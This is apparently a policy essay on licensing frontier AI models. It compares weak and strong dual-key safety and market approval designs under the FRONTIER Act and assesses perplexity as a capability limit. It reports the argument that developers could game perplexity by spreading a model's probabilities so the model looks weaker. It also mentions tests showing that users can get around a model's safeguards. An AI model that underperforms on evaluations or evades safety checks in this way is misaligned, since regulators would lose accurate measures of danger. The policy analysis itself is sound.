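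The FRONTIER Act applies its heaviest duties to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. But a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, and a small one can obtain a capable model by copying or adapting someone else's. US aviation regulators approve both the airline and the aircraft for similar reasons. AI regulators would do best to let only approved developers run their own routine tests, and to decide separately on any model that crosses a danger threshold.

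Finally, models change after approval. Nguyen and colleagues argue that one-time certification fails for systems that change between measurements. They propose certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead. That would help with small updates, but a sound process can still miss a large jump in ability, so a regulator would also need a rule for when to retest the model.

### What a capability approval would measure

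On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

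Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new token (a word or part of a word), gives a probability to every token that could come next. The tester records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared. For N tokens with recorded probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive tokens, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

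Perplexity is a useful measure because it is easy to calculate and tends to fall predictably as developers use more computing power. It is also harder to max out than an exam, on which every good model eventually scores close to 100 percent.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. Perplexity is an average over all the text in the test, so a dangerous improvement in one subject can barely change it. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns breaking into computers, and a new model's perplexity on those tokens falls from 16 to 2. If nothing else changes, an overall perplexity of 5.000 would fall only to 4.999.

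Kaplan also argued that perplexity is easy to game. A developer trying to stay under a limit could make its model look weaker by spreading the model's probabilities more evenly. If the probability of a correct token fell from 80 percent to 60 percent, perplexity on that token would rise from 1.25 to 1.67, but the model would still choose the same token.

The third objection concerns reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, such as writing a working program. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan warned that a perplexity limit would push developers toward more of this training. They would have a reason to improve the abilities the limit measured least well.

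Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the test for a safety approval, but it could still be one of several signals that prompt a regulator to look more closely. The FRONTIER Act relies on another rough signal, a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. This has a similar weakness because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, even though they would need to lower it if smaller training runs became more dangerous.

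The approval should depend on how the model performs on dangerous tasks. Evaluators could ask it to break into a simulated company network, first with its safeguards removed, to show what someone who stole the model could do, and then with them in place, to show what a customer could do. Each test would need many attempts. If the model failed 20 times out of 20 with its safeguards on, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It would have to fail about 3,000 times in a row to bring that upper limit down to 0.1 percent.

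Someone would also have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's June blueprint would not let CAISI make a binding decision on this. An agreement among developers would leave the decision to competing companies, each with a reason to judge its own safeguards generously. A limit enforced by a public body would come much closer to a safety approval.

### One model under two designs

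Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0. It wants to use the model internally right away and start selling it on day 90, in a coding assistant for businesses and a homework tutor for children. The safety regulator needs 90 days to test the model, but the law gives it 60. The tests will show that the model can break into a typical hospital network and that users can get around its safeguards.

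In a weak dual-key design, only a sale triggers the two reviews, so the developer applies on day 30. The market regulator checks the advertising and the protections for children, and approves both products. The safety regulator misses its deadline on day 90, which counts as clearance, so sales begin. The safety regulator finishes its tests on day 120 and can publish the alarming results, but it cannot stop the sales. This design is roughly OpenAI's blueprint with a market approval added.

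In a strong design, the developer needs safety approval before it uses the model outside an approved isolated environment. For example, a developer might apply on day 0. If the safety regulator misses its deadline on day 60, the model stays in isolation while the tests continue. If the regulator then refuses approval on day 90, the developer takes 40 days to improve the safeguards, and retesting takes 20 days, the products can go on sale on day 150. The market regulator finishes its work in the meantime, so it adds no further delay.

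The table also shows what happens if a government changes only one part of the weak design.

| Design | Days of internal use before results | Days on sale before results | Can a bad result stop sales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak design | 120 | 30 | No |
| Internal use also needs clearance | 30 | 0 | No |
| A missed deadline means waiting | 120 | 0 | No |
| The safety regulator can block sales | 120 | 30 | Yes |
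| Strong design | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Moving the trigger to internal use makes the developer apply earlier, which removes most of the untested use. Changing the default for a missed deadline keeps the model off the market until the results arrive, but the developer can then sell it whatever they show. A power to block sales, by itself, takes effect only after customers have had the model for a month. A government would need all three changes to close the gap.

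The market approval does not change the hacking risk in any row. A government might reasonably want it because it protects children who use the tutor, but adding it to a weak safety approval would not make the model safer for the hospital.

The strong design burdens the developer less than it might seem. If the model had passed its tests, the developer could have started selling it on day 90 under either design. Under the strong design, it would also have lost 90 days of ordinary internal use, a serious loss for a company that relies on its newest models for research. Letting the developer work with the model in the isolated environment would reduce that loss.

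Suppose researchers find a new way around the safeguards on day 300, and the safety regulator suspends its approval. If the approvals are independent, both products stay on sale until the market regulator acts. If the approvals are linked as in California, sales stop the same day. But an automatic link would also cut pupils off from the tutor, even if nobody could use it for hacking. The safety regulator should therefore be able to restrict the dangerous functions and leave a product running if its developer can show that users cannot reach those functions.

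A suspension by the market regulator should have a narrower effect. If the tutor's advertising misled parents, the regulator could stop the tutor without affecting the coding assistant. Evidence that the model itself was dangerous should go to the safety regulator immediately. When the safety regulator restores an approval, the products should return automatically unless the fix changed something the market regulator checked.

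The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Letting the model run programs for two days without supervision would probably count. Extra training that made it better at hacking, with no new feature, might not, though the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria. If a change did count, the developer would have to publish a new report but would not have to wait for approval.

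A strong design would cover changes to the model's abilities as well as its features, but it couldn't require a full review of every update. A developer that updated its model every week would need 52 reviews a year, or 4,680 days of testing at 90 days each. If the regulator ran a two-day check on each update and a full review of only the two largest, testing would take 284 days, which one team could manage. The developer could release urgent security fixes immediately and have them checked afterwards.
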